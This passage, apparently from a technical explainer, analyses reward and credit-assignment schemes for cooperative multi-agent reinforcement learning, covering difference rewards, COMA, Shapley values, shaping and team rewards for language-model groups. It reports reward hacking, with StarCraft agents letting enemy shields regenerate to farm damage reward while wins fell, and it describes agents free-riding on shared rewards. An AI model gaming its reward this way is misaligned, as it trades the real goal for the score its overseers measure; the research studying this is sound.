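OpenAI changed several parts of its reward at once, so we can't tell from its results what each change did. The three-hit game allows a cleaner comparison. We again use two agents, a kill reward K of 5, a penalty c of 0.1 per hit and a discount factor γ of 0.95. Under a final-blow reward, each agent makes the opening hit with a probability of only 0.52 per turn.

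The table gives an agent's expected return under each of six reward rules if its teammate strikes this turn, first when this enemy has three hits left and then when it has one.

| Payment rule | Three left: strike | Three left: wait | One left: strike | One left: wait | Who opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final blow only | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 0 | Each with probability 0.52 |
| Damage, 1.67 per hit | 2.26 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0 | Both |
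| Final blow, plus 1 for an assist | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.90 | 1.00 | Both |
| Final blow, plus 0.2 each for striking together | 2.57 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 0 | Both |
| Equal split of the prize, own costs | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.50 | Each with probability 0.52 |
| Average of all rewards and costs | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.40 | 2.45 | Either one |

The figures hold if the agents play equilibrium strategies for the rest of the fight, and if the same coin toss as before applies when both agents strike and one hit would be enough.

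### Paying for damage

Rewarding damage splits the 5 into three rewards of 1.67, one for each useful hit. The opener then earns 1.57 immediately, after the 0.1 penalty for attacking, and loses nothing if a teammate finishes the enemy. Both agents attack on both turns, so they make four hits when three would be enough, which wastes 0.1. The designer only needs to record how much health each attack removes, not who attacked earlier.

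The rule rewards waiting when the target heals, as it does in Battle. Suppose the reward is 0.5 per point of damage, so a full hit earns 1, or 0.9 after the attack penalty. A lone agent that kills a healthy enemy as fast as it can has a return of about 4.55 at γ = 0.99. If it stops after five hits and then strikes only when the enemy has recovered enough to survive, its return is about 8.41, provided the enemy never fights back and the game never ends.

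Trained agents have found this trick. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. By default, SMAC rewards the whole team for damage, kills and victory. Some enemies have shields that regenerate when nobody is attacking them. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Samvelyan recalls that agents that could have killed these enemies instead let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

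*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same behaviour in a battle of three long-range units against five shielded close-range ones. The agents won almost every time after a little training, but later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. They shared one team reward, so competition for kills cannot have caused this.

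Subtracting reward when an enemy heals would stop agents from gaining extra reward by damaging it again. OpenAI's reward did this for enemy heroes because it depended on their current health.

Rewarding damage can also make the final blow unattractive. Killing an enemy with 0.5 health points left earns only 0.25, or 0.15 after the 0.1 penalty, while hitting a healthy enemy next to it earns 0.9. An agent would therefore leave the wounded enemy alive, able to keep fighting and heal. SMAC's separate rewards for kills and victory reduce this incentive, although they did not stop agents from farming shields.

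### Bonuses for assists and for attacking together

An assist bonus keeps the final-blow reward and adds a payment for teammates who helped. In the table, an agent receives a bonus of 1 if it hit the enemy on an earlier turn and its teammate lands the final blow. The agent that hits first then has an even chance of receiving 5 or 1, while a teammate that waited has an even chance of receiving 5 or nothing. Hitting first is better than waiting if half the bonus, discounted by one turn, exceeds the cost of a hit, c. When c is 0.1, the bonus must exceed 0.21. If danger raises c to 1, the bonus must exceed 2.1.

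A very large assist bonus moves the waiting to the end of the fight. Tencent's agents for five-against-five games received as much for an assist as for a kill. Suppose the same holds here, both agents have already hit the enemy, and one more hit will kill it. Each will receive 5 whoever strikes, so each would rather let the other strike and lose the 0.1. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each strikes with probability 0.71 per turn. If striking subtracts 1 instead of 0.1, that probability drops to 0.17, and neither agent strikes on about 69% of turns.

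An agent can also qualify for the bonus with a single light hit and then wait for its teammates to kill the enemy. To prevent this, a designer could scale the bonus to the damage done, but that brings back some of the problems of rewarding damage. A distance rule like Dota 2's keeps helpers close to the fight, but it can also reward them for standing there. All these versions require a record of who hit each enemy and when.

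A *joint-attack bonus* rewards agents for striking the same target in the same turn. It removes the reason to wait if it is larger than what an agent loses by striking, because the agent then gains by joining its teammate. In the table, both agents strike and each receives 0.2.

*Tactical Reward Shaping* (Zhang and Rosendo, 2019) used this idea to train two robots for a shooting competition. It started from the *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. One enemy robot was the stag and the other was the hare.

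| | Teammate attacks the stag | Teammate attacks the hare |
|---|---|---|
| Robot attacks the stag | 3 | 0 |
| Robot attacks the hare | 2 | 1 |

*Payoff to the robot in each case.*

Attacking the stag is best if the teammate is more than 50% likely to attack it too. Otherwise the hare is better, so two robots that each predict the other is unlikely to attack the stag can stay with the worse outcome. Zhang and Rosendo avoided much of this difficulty by choosing the stag as the robots' target. They also rewarded each robot for being close to the stag, and raised the reward when both attacked it.

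The trained robots then played against robots that used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and also tried to get two robots against one. The A* robots did so first in 89% to 94% of matches and the trained robots in 13% to 24%. This compares two ways of choosing a path and does not measure what the bonus added, but it suggests that much of the coordination problem disappears once the designer has named a common target.

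If one hit would kill an enemy, the bonus still gives a second agent 0.2 for hitting it too, and that agent may leave another enemy unattended to do so. StarCraft players call this *overkill*. A designer can withhold the bonus when one hit would be enough, but the game then has to calculate how many hits each enemy needs.

Changing the rules of combat has a similar effect to a bonus. Lapan describes a MAgent hunting game in which a tiger's attack on a deer counts only if a second tiger attacks at the same time, so no tiger can leave the first hit to another. But the reward is harder to discover. With Battle's 21 actions, two agents acting at random would both strike the same neighbour on only one turn in 441.

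### Splitting the prize but not the costs

Splitting the kill reward equally prevents agents from stealing kills, but it does not remove the reason to wait when the enemy has three hits left. Each agent receives 2.5 when the enemy dies, whoever kills it. This equals the expected reward at that point under the final-blow rule, where each agent has an even chance of receiving 5. An agent also still saves 0.1 if its teammate attacks first.

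The split also creates a new reason to wait at the end. With one hit left and a teammate about to strike, waiting is worth 2.5 and striking 2.4. Both agents struck at once under the final-blow reward, but now each strikes with a probability of about 0.55, and on 21% of turns neither does. If the last hit is dangerous and carries a penalty of 1, each agent's probability of striking falls to 0.07.

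Free-riding gets worse in a large team. If an army of 64 divides the reward of 5 equally, each agent receives 0.078 for a kill, which is less than the 0.1 that the attacker loses by making the killing hit. An agent standing alone beside a nearly dead enemy would then earn more by leaving it alive.

An equal split helps an opener that has no chance at the final blow. Suppose one agent makes the first hit and has to retreat, and its teammate makes the other two hits. The opener's return is −0.1 under the final-blow reward, so it would never open, but about 2.16 under an equal split. Whether the split helps the team therefore depends on whether openers usually stay close enough to compete for the final blow.

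### Averaging the costs as well

If the agents also share the penalties, each receives half of the pair's total reward. This is what happens when OpenAI's team spirit parameter is 1. With three hits left, the best plan is for one agent to open and for both to strike on the next turn. The pair's total return is −0.1 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 4.46, so each agent gets 2.23 whichever one opens, and neither has a reason to prefer that the other open.

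When only one more hit is needed and the teammate strikes, waiting is still worth slightly more to the agent than striking (2.45 against 2.40). This time the agent is right to wait, because a second hit is unnecessary and would lower the pair's total by 0.1. If the teammate does not strike, the agent does best to strike.

The agents now have identical interests, but they still have to settle who strikes. If they can't agree and each strikes at random, as in the earlier equilibria, each does so with probability 0.76, and neither strikes on about 6% of turns. Even if both always strike, the pair loses only about 0.1 in total.

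The designer needs only the sum of the team's rewards to use this rule, but the rule makes learning harder for the agents. In an army of 64, teammates account for 98% of the variance in the averaged reward, by the same calculation that gave 80% for OpenAI's teams of five. The 0.1 penalty for an agent's own hit lowers the average by 0.0016.

### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* keeps the team's goal but removes much of this noise. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

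Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, d))

Here r is the team's reward, s is the state, u lists all the agents' actions, and u₋ᵢ lists everyone's except agent i's. The second term is the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action d, such as waiting. Agent i's action does not affect that term, so any action of its that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward that turn.

Suppose the target needs one more hit and only one agent strikes. The team earns 4.9 and would otherwise have earned nothing, so the striker's difference reward is 4.9. If both agents strike, the team earns 4.8 but would have earned 4.9 if one of them had held back, so each agent's difference reward is −0.1. Difference rewards therefore discourage overkill, unlike payment for damage and joint-attack bonuses.

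The set-up hit is harder to credit. On the turn when an agent opens, the team's reward is −0.1. It would have been zero if the agent had waited, and the kill comes later, so the agent's difference reward is −0.1. On the next turn both agents strike an enemy with two hits left. The enemy would have survived if either had held back, so each agent receives 4.9. The opener's return is 4.555 and its teammate's is 4.655. Difference rewards calculated one turn at a time therefore restore the 0.1 advantage of leaving the opening hit to a teammate.

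To credit the opener properly, the designer has to compare whole returns. If the agent opens, the pair's return is 4.46. If it waits one turn and the pair then follows the same plan, the return is 0.95 × 4.46, or about 4.24, so opening adds 0.22. If the teammate has already decided to open, a second hit on the same turn lowers the pair's return by 0.005, so the agent can see that its hit is not needed.

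The answer also depends on what the comparison leaves out. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent. A teammate alone would need three turns and earn a return of 4.23, so the agent's presence adds 0.23. The two figures are close here but would be far apart if the enemy were too strong for one agent.

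All this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and replay it with one action changed. Each agent needs its own replay on every turn, so a 200-turn battle with 64 agents needs 12,800 replays, and each takes more computation if it has to run to the end of the fight. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft does not allow such replays. The designer also has to choose the default action, and the right choice is often unclear. For example, waiting is a natural default for an attacker but less so for an agent whose job is to block a path.

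### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster's team developed COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, to avoid both requirements. During training, COMA uses a *critic*, a neural network that sees the full state and everyone's actions and estimates the team's return, Q(s, u). It then judges agent i's action by its *advantage*:

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ))

The sum runs over all the actions u′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, and πᵢ is the probability its current policy gives each one. The result is a *counterfactual baseline*, the critic's average estimate of the return when the other agents' actions are held fixed and agent i follows its current policy. This baseline replaces the default action.

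Suppose three hits are left, the teammate is waiting, and the critic estimates a return of 4.46 if the agent strikes and 4.24 if it waits. The agent currently strikes a quarter of the time, so its baseline is 0.25 × 4.46 + 0.75 × 4.24 = 4.295. Striking has an advantage of 0.165 and waiting has one of −0.055, so training makes striking more likely. Because the critic estimates the whole return, the set-up hit gets credit for the later kill without a replay. The advantages average to zero over the agent's own choices, and Foerster's team proves that the baseline therefore does not bias learning.

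"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tests COMA in StarCraft battles with teams of three to five. Every agent received the same reward, based on damage dealt, damage taken, kills and victory. The closest comparison is a version with the same central critic but an ordinary baseline, which does not single out one agent's action.

| Battle | COMA | Ordinary baseline | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
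| 3 marines a side | 87% | 83% | 35% |
| 5 marines a side | 81% | 71% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths a side | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 47% | 39% | 63% |

*Average share of battles won, from the experiments of Foerster and colleagues.*

COMA did better than the ordinary baseline in all four battles, though the gap with three marines is within the margin of error. In the mixed battle it still did worse than a simple rule of running into range and attacking one enemy at a time. The agents in these battles shared their reward, so none of them could lose a kill to a teammate, and COMA only helped them infer which actions had been useful. If a critic estimated each agent's own final-blow reward instead, the agents would learn more accurately that waiting is worth 0.1 more.

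COMA needs no special knowledge of the game, but it must be trained centrally with access to the full state. The critic's input grows with the number of agents, and Foerster and colleagues expected both the critic and exploration to become harder to manage in large teams.

### The Shapley value

Difference rewards can add up to more or less than the team earned. In the two-hit attack above, they came to 9.8 for a turn on which the team earned 4.8. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the exact total. It imagines the team assembling one member at a time and averages what each member adds over every possible order:

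φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include agent i, n is the size of the team, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what that group achieves without the others.

Suppose agent A hits the enemy twice, and then B and C strike together although one more hit would kill it. A's hits are enough with either B's or C's, but B and C cannot kill the enemy without A. A completes the kill in four of the six possible orders, and B and C in one each, so their shares of the reward of 5 are about 3.33, 0.83 and 0.83. Difference rewards for the kill would give A 5 and B and C nothing, since the enemy would still have died if only one of B and C had not struck. If B and C both learned from this that their hits were useless, both might stop attacking.

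A fair division may not remove the reason to wait. In the two-agent fight, the opener makes two of the three hits and its teammate makes one. Neither agent's hits would have killed the enemy alone, so the Shapley value gives each agent 2.5, even though the opener bears the cost of one more hit. Including the costs in v does not help, because each cost depends on one agent's action and the formula assigns it entirely to that agent. The returns are again 2.18 for opening and 2.28 for letting the teammate open. Rewarding damage reflects less accurately whose hits were necessary, but it does reward the extra hit.

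The designer must know or estimate what every possible group would have achieved. Five agents can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and 64 agents can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so methods for large teams use approximations. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests one such method, SHAQ, on StarCraft battles where the reward includes damage, 10 points for each kill and 200 for victory.

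### Extra rewards that leave the equilibria alone

A designer could also keep the final-blow reward and add something to guide the agents towards useful states. This is *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong in the same way as payment for damage. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that do not have a particular form. The safe form is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds

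F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the game moves from state s to state s′. An agent that improves the state gains reward, and it gives the reward back if the state gets worse again. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that for a single agent this leaves the best policy unchanged. It also proves that no other kind of added reward can promise this in every environment.

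Over a fight that lasts T turns, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero once the fight is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount. The agent's best reply therefore stays the same, so shaping doesn't change the game's Nash equilibria.

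This guarantee means that potential-based shaping cannot remove the reason to wait. Suppose the enemy has a potential of 0 with three hits left, 1 with two left, 2 with one left, and 0 when it is dead. One agent strikes first, and both strike on the next turn.

| Agent | Shaping | First turn | Second turn | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | No | −0.10 | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| Opener | Yes | 0.85 | 1.40 | 2.18 |
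| Teammate | No | 0 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| Teammate | Yes | 0.95 | 1.40 | 2.28 |

The opener now gets an immediate reward for the first hit, but the teammate also gets one for idling, because both agents see the enemy's health fall. A potential that counted only an agent's own hits would not help either. The opener alone would gain 0.95 on the first turn but would lose the same amount, after discounting, when the enemy died and the opener's potential returned to zero. MAgent2's bonus of 0.2 for a hit can remove hesitation because agents keep it. For the same reason, agents can collect it repeatedly from an enemy that heals.

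Shaping can still help agents that fail to open because they have not yet learned what opening is worth. With a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, the first set-up hit lowers the estimated value of opening to −0.05. With the potential above, the same hit raises it to about 0.43, before the agent has seen a kill. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-values at the potential of each state. The designer needs a rough idea of which states are promising, and a poor guess can slow the agents' learning.

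They also show that shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach by changing what the agents explore. In the three-hit game, a designer could give only one agent a potential that rises as the enemy weakens. That agent might try opening earlier and more often, its teammate might learn to rely on it, and the pair might settle on the equilibrium in which that agent always opens. The opener would still earn 0.1 less than its teammate, but the agents would no longer both wait.

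### Spreading a team reward over agents and turns

TAR² is a recent attempt to combine detailed credit with this guarantee. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, start from a single team reward that arrives when the game ends, and divide it among agents and turns:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share of turn t) × (turn t's share of the game) × R

R is the team's final reward. The turns' shares add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares within each turn. A neural network learns the shares from recorded games by predicting the final reward. It accounts for how the game ended and estimates each agent's contribution by approximating the Shapley value.

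Suppose R is 5 and the three-hit fight takes two turns. The network assigns 40% of the reward to the first turn and 60% to the second. It gives the opener 90% of the first turn's share and each agent half of the second's. The opener receives 1.8 for the first turn and 1.5 for the second, a total of 3.3, and its teammate receives 1.7. The opener's reward arrives on the turn when it acted, so it is easier to learn from.

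There is a gap in Kapoor and colleagues' argument that TAR² is potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the best policies. If the argument held, TAR² could not remove waiting that is already an equilibrium. The argument assumes a discount factor of 1 and defines an agent's potential as the final reward multiplied by the shares the agent has collected so far. This potential depends on how the game ends and on what the agents did along the way, but the theorems of Ng's team and of Devlin and Kudenko require a function of the state. The potential also does not return to a fixed value at the end. In the example it ends at 3.3 for the opener and 1.7 for the teammate, so an agent can raise its total by changing its behaviour, which true potential-based shaping would not allow.

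Kapoor's team also claims that TAR² changes the size of each learning step but not its direction. That would be true if an agent's share of the reward were the same in every game. But suppose one course of action earns the team 5, of which the agent gets 30%, and another earns the team 4, of which it gets 80%. The agent receives 1.5 from the first and 3.2 from the second, so it learns to prefer the second, which is worse for the team. The same happens if the agent also receives the full team reward, as in the paper's formal definition, because the totals are then 6.5 and 7.2.

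The gap can either discourage or encourage waiting. If agents bore their own attack costs, shares like those in the example would easily outweigh the 0.1 that an agent saves by waiting. A network that gave most of the credit to final blows would instead encourage agents to wait. The designer does not have to specify the shares, but cannot be sure in advance which effect they will have.

Agents trained with TAR² learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents trained with four other ways of redistributing a final reward, in three football scenarios and three StarCraft-like battles. Learning became unstable when the researchers removed the requirement that the shares add up to the true reward. They also calculate that the noise in each agent's learning updates grows roughly in proportion to team size. Finer credit is meant to reduce this noise.

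Kapoor's team measured success by the agents' reward rather than how often they won, because reward also reflects partial progress. In battles that reward damage, a higher reward does not always mean more wins, as with the agents that kept shielded enemies alive.

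## Does sharing the reward make agents lazy?

Sharing the reward can make some agents *lazy*, meaning that they learn to do little because they are rewarded for their teammates' successes. But it can also lead agents to do useful work that goes unrewarded when only the final blow counts.

Sharing the reward can make an agent lazy even when acting carries no penalty. Suppose two agents split a kill reward of 5, and one stands still while the other makes the kill. With a learning rate of 0.5, Q-learning raises the idle agent's estimate for standing still in that situation from 0 to 1.25. Standing still did not help, but the agent may have little experience of attacking there to compare it with. It then stands still more often, which gives it fewer chances to discover that attacking is better. More exploration could correct this mistake, whereas an agent that free-rides to avoid a penalty for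 hitting is responding correctly to its incentives.

Several researchers have each trained agents in a single game under both individual and shared rewards. Their results conflict, largely because the games differ in how much the agents depend on each other.

### When one attacker is enough

In simulated air combat, individual reward worked better. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained teams of two aircraft to fight two opponents. One type was fast and agile and carried rockets. The other was slower and had no rockets, but its cannon had more than twice the range. A kill earned a reward of between 1 and 2, depending on the attacker's position and ammunition. An aircraft received a penalty of 2 if an opponent shot it down, 2 if it shot down a teammate and 5 if it left the area.

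Under the shared reward, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its teammate's, including penalties. The researchers tested each version in 1,000 battles against opponents that followed fixed rules. The individual reward did best and the shared reward did worst, although rewards during training had not clearly favoured either. The paper shows the comparison only in graphs.

With individual rewards, both types of aircraft averaged about 1. With sharing, the agile aircraft's average rose and the slower aircraft's fell, which the researchers took as a possible sign of laziness. If the plotted rewards include the shared half, unchanged behaviour would have raised both averages to about 1.5. The agile aircraft's gain may then come partly from how the researchers counted rewards, but the slower aircraft's drop must come from worse results. It might have attacked less, died more often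 or left the area more often. The paper breaks down kills and losses for the individual reward and for a version with an extra friendly-fire penalty, but not for the shared reward.

Sharing the reward could discourage attacks here, as a simple example shows. One cannon hit or rocket can destroy an aircraft, so a single attacker is often enough. Suppose a kill is worth 1.5, and a second aircraft is deciding whether to join its teammate's attack. If it joins, it has an even chance of getting the kill, but it also risks dying, for which it loses 2. The table gives the highest risk of death at which joining is still worthwhile, assuming that joining does not change the teammate's own risk.

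| Situation | Individual reward | Half the teammate's reward added |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate would get the kill anyway | 37.5% | 19% |
| The kill needs both aircraft | 37.5% | 56% |

Sharing the reward makes an aircraft less willing to compete for a kill its team would get anyway, and more willing to help with one that needs two attackers. Individual reward does not distinguish between the two cases.

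The weaker aircraft is the first to stop attacking. If it would win only 20% of contested kills, it should accept a risk of up to 15% under individual reward, but only 7.5% under sharing. Its stronger teammate, which wins the other 80%, should still accept 30% under sharing. This fits the pattern in the training rewards. Skipping one unnecessary attack doesn't harm the team, but an aircraft that learns to hold back in general leaves its teammate outnumbered.

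### When the prey needs two hunters

Sharing had the opposite effect in a chase where a lone predator usually failed to catch the prey. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey that could accelerate faster than they could. Under individual reward, only the predator that touched the prey received 1, while under shared reward every predator did. Moving carried no penalty, but a predator lost 1 for leaving the area. Each predator had its own network and learned separately.

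The individual reward is a final-blow reward for a target that dies at the first touch. Predators can't weaken the prey first, but one can block its escape while another chases it. Like a set-up hit, blocking helps the team only if a teammate then catches the prey.

Pairs that shared the reward caught the prey much more often than expected for two hunters working independently. Pairs with individual rewards did not clearly do better than expected. To see why, the researchers mapped where each animal spent its time and calculated how closely each predator's map matched the prey's.

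| Two predators | Match for predator 1 | Match for predator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 |

*Correlation between the places each predator and the prey occupied, from the experiments of Tsutsui and colleagues.*

Both predators chased the prey when they had individual rewards, but when they shared rewards, one chased while the other kept to a few places and cut off the prey's escape. The pair did better because of the second predator's position, although it would have seemed lazy to anyone who measured effort by how closely an agent pursued the prey.

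With three predators, sharing the reward made little difference to how often they caught the prey. Predators rewarded individually also sometimes blocked its path, helped by the walls and by the others' pursuit. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the limited space made this possible.

The ten random seeds in these tests set the starting positions, not separate training runs, so the results don't show how reliably training would produce a chaser and a blocker. The sharing rule also gave everyone the full reward instead of dividing it, so a second hunter did not make a catch worth less to the first.

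### Knights, archers and seven rewards

*Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis by Ševčík (2026), compared seven rewards in an extended version of Knights, Archers and Zombies. Two knights with maces and two archers defend the bottom of the screen from zombies that come down from the top. The game ends when all four defenders are dead, a zombie gets through or 900 steps pass. Ševčík added bosses that kill on contact, enemies that grow tougher over time, and zombies with shields that only knights can break.

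The basic reward gives the agent that lands the killing blow 1 for an ordinary zombie, 1.5 for a shielded one and 3 for a boss. The one exception to rewarding only the final blow is that a knight also earns 0.75 for breaking a shield, no matter who kills the zombie afterwards. Attacking carries no penalty. The other six rewards modify this basic one.

| Reward | Change to the basic reward | Average game length |
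|---|---|---|
| Survival | Adds a small reward for every living agent each step, and takes 2 from each survivor when a teammate dies | 701 ± 6 |
| Shared among attackers | Splits half of each kill reward equally among agents attacking on that step | 609 ± 64 |
| Shared with nearby allies | Gives allies within 200 pixels an extra 70% of the kill reward to divide | 583 ± 23 |
| Individual kills | None | 556 ± 28 |
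| Equal experience | Penalizes unequal experience and rewards the least experienced agent for catching up | 553 ± 32 |
| Competitive | Gives the killer a bonus and charges it to teammates | 534 ± 81 |
| Territorial | Assigns archers and knights to separate halves of the screen | 432 ± 63 |

*Steps survived, with the standard deviation over five training runs, from Ševčík's experiments.*

Sharing the reward among attackers beat rewarding individual kills by 53 steps, or about 1.7 standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance. The survival reward's lead is far too large to be chance, but that reward is given directly for staying alive, which is also what the test measures. Its lead does not show that agents would do as well on another measure, such as how many bosses they killed.

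Ševčík repeated the training with four changes to the game or the networks. In the main set-up, each agent sees only 400 pixels around it, the knights share one network and the archers share another.

| Reward | Full view of the map | Separate network for each agent | One network for all | Archers can break shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 584 | 510 | 504 | 573 |
| Shared among attackers | 666 | 508 | 586 | 668 |
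| Shared with nearby allies | 539 | 538 | 480 | 634 |
| Individual kills | 502 | 510 | 379 | 572 |

These results support sharing more strongly than those from the main set-up. In three of the four variations, teams that shared the reward among attackers lasted 97 to 207 steps longer than teams with individual kill rewards. In the fourth, where each agent had its own network, the two were level. This is surprising because an agent with its own network cannot learn from a teammate's kill reward, so sharing might be expected to help it most. But the results under sharing varied widely in that variation, with a standard deviation of 95 steps.

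The ranking of the rewards also depends on how much the roles rely on each other. When only knights could break shields, the survival reward performed best because archers learned to stay behind the knights and knights learned to choose their fights carefully. Once archers could break shields too, losing a knight mattered less, and the survival reward did no better than rewarding individual kills. Sharing the reward among attackers then performed best.

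### Busy agents that add little

The rule for sharing among attackers is meant to exclude idle agents. If three agents attack on the step when a boss dies, the killer receives 2 of the 3 points and the others receive 0.5 each. An agent that stands still gets nothing. But any agent that chose to attack qualifies, even an archer firing at empty ground.

The trained archers attacked on 67% of steps, compared with 27% under the survival reward and 21% when nearby allies shared the reward. Ševčík then removed one agent at a time and measured how much sooner the games ended.

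| Reward | Steps lost without one archer | Steps lost without one knight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among attackers | 2 | 360 |
| Competitive | 4 | 274 |
| Territorial | 6 | 122 |
| Individual kills | 36 | 300 |
| Survival | 37 | 451 |
| Equal experience | 74 | 293 |
| Shared with nearby allies | 80 | 321 |

When agents were rewarded for attacking, removing one of a team's busy archers had almost no effect, so an archer's activity is a poor guide to its contribution. Sharing the reward does not fully explain why the archer was dispensable, because removing one had nearly as little effect under the competitive reward, which punishes agents for their teammates' kills. One archer may be enough for the styles of play seen under these two rewards.

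The rule for nearby allies did not stop agents from being useful in a fight, though it looks easier to exploit because an agent can earn reward just by following a teammate. The agents did stay close together, but their teams suffered most from the loss of an archer.

Agents were most clearly idle under the reward for equal experience. Ševčík reports that archers often held their fire, and that they survived for a smaller part of the game than under any other reward. Under this rule, the least experienced agent's next kill is worth 2.5 instead of 1. This may have given agents some reason to fall behind, although Ševčík did not test this.

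The study also complicates the case for focus fire. Across all runs in the main set-up, teams whose members attacked the same enemy more often had shorter games, with a correlation of −0.795. (A shorter paper by Ševčík, *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives −0.759.) Among runs with the same reward, the correlation was only −0.117. The territorial reward produced the most focus fire and the shortest games, probably because shielded zombies appeared on both sides of the screen and drew the knights out of their half.

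Ordinary zombies start with only 2 health points, so a second attacker may often be wasted on them. When archers could break shields, focus fire correlated with longer games under the two sharing rules and with shorter games under the survival reward. These correlations come from at most ten runs per reward, and they give no reason to expect focus fire to be harmful in Battle, where enemies are much tougher.

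### Why small teams gain the most

With a shared reward, an agent can learn to do preparatory work that it would otherwise have to learn from a delayed reward. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe a world with two places. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward available at the second. An agent alone has to visit the first place, move to the second and trace the reward back to the earlier visit.

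With a teammate, an agent can get a reward signal sooner. If one agent prepares the next reward while the other collects the last one, and they split rewards equally, the preparing agent receives half a reward on the same step. That reward comes from an earlier preparation, but it still raises the estimated value of preparing. With more teammates, somebody is more likely to be collecting a reward at that moment, but each agent's share is smaller.

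The second effect eventually outweighs the first. Radke et al. prove that as a team grows, an equally shared reward approaches the average reward in the environment whatever any one agent does, so its variation carries almost no information about that agent's action. In a large enough team, preparing, collecting and standing still all seem to bring the same return, so a lazy agent has no reason to change.

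The researchers tested this in several games:

- In an extended version of the two-place world, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams added little, and their estimates for different actions moved closer together.
- In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for every apple they pick, but apples grow back only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Teams of two and four did best. Half of their members cleaned and half picked apples.
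- In Neural MMO, agents must keep up their supplies of both food and water. An agent alone earned nothing, and teams of two to four did best.

Cleaning the river is much like making a set-up hit, since it earns the cleaner nothing directly but lets others collect rewards. In a team of four, the two cleaners worked on different parts of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch. Those two were still working, so the problem was poor division of labor rather than laziness.

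A team of one was alone in the world, and each larger team added agents, so the experiments did not compare individual and shared rewards in a population of fixed size. Cleanup has a limited supply of apples, so some of the decline in average reward would occur even if every agent behaved perfectly. The overlap between cleaners is better evidence that the agents had trouble learning, because it is a difference in their behavior.

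A best size of two to four also fits OpenAI's early tests, in which teams of five learned the basics of Dota 2 fastest when they didn't share rewards. This range is not a general limit, because two or three kinds of work covered most of what the team needed in each of these games. A tougher target might support a larger team.

### Language models that search together

The same choice of reward arises when language models are trained as a team, and one such task closely resembles the final-blow setting. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of four small models to find the exit from a maze of branching rooms. Each model explores its own copy of the maze and can send messages to the others. When one model reaches the exit, the search ends for all four.

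If each model is rewarded only for its own success, at most one of the four can earn anything. A model that tells the others a branch is empty saves them time and makes one of them more likely to reach the exit first. Each model therefore has good reason to keep quiet, just as an agent in Battle has good reason to let a teammate make the set-up hit.

Under the team reward, all four models receive

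R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if any agent in the group finds the exit and 0 otherwise. The group may use up to 32,768 tokens, the pieces of text that the models generate, so a 100-token message lowers the reward for a successful search by about 0.0008. Because a successful search always earns at least 0.75, the message is worthwhile if it raises the group's chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points.

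Jha and colleagues report that individual rewards created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. With the team reward, communicating models cut repeated exploration by nearly half. They also beat groups of independently trained models by up to 9.4 percentage points, with the same training budget and token allowance per model.

The models did this without any estimate of who had contributed what. Training compares eight attempts at the same problem, each by a separate team, and reinforces everything written by every member of the teams that did better. A silent member of a successful team therefore gets the same credit as the member that found the exit. This could encourage laziness, but the token penalty makes silence valuable when a model has nothing useful to add, because stopping reduces the whole team's token use.

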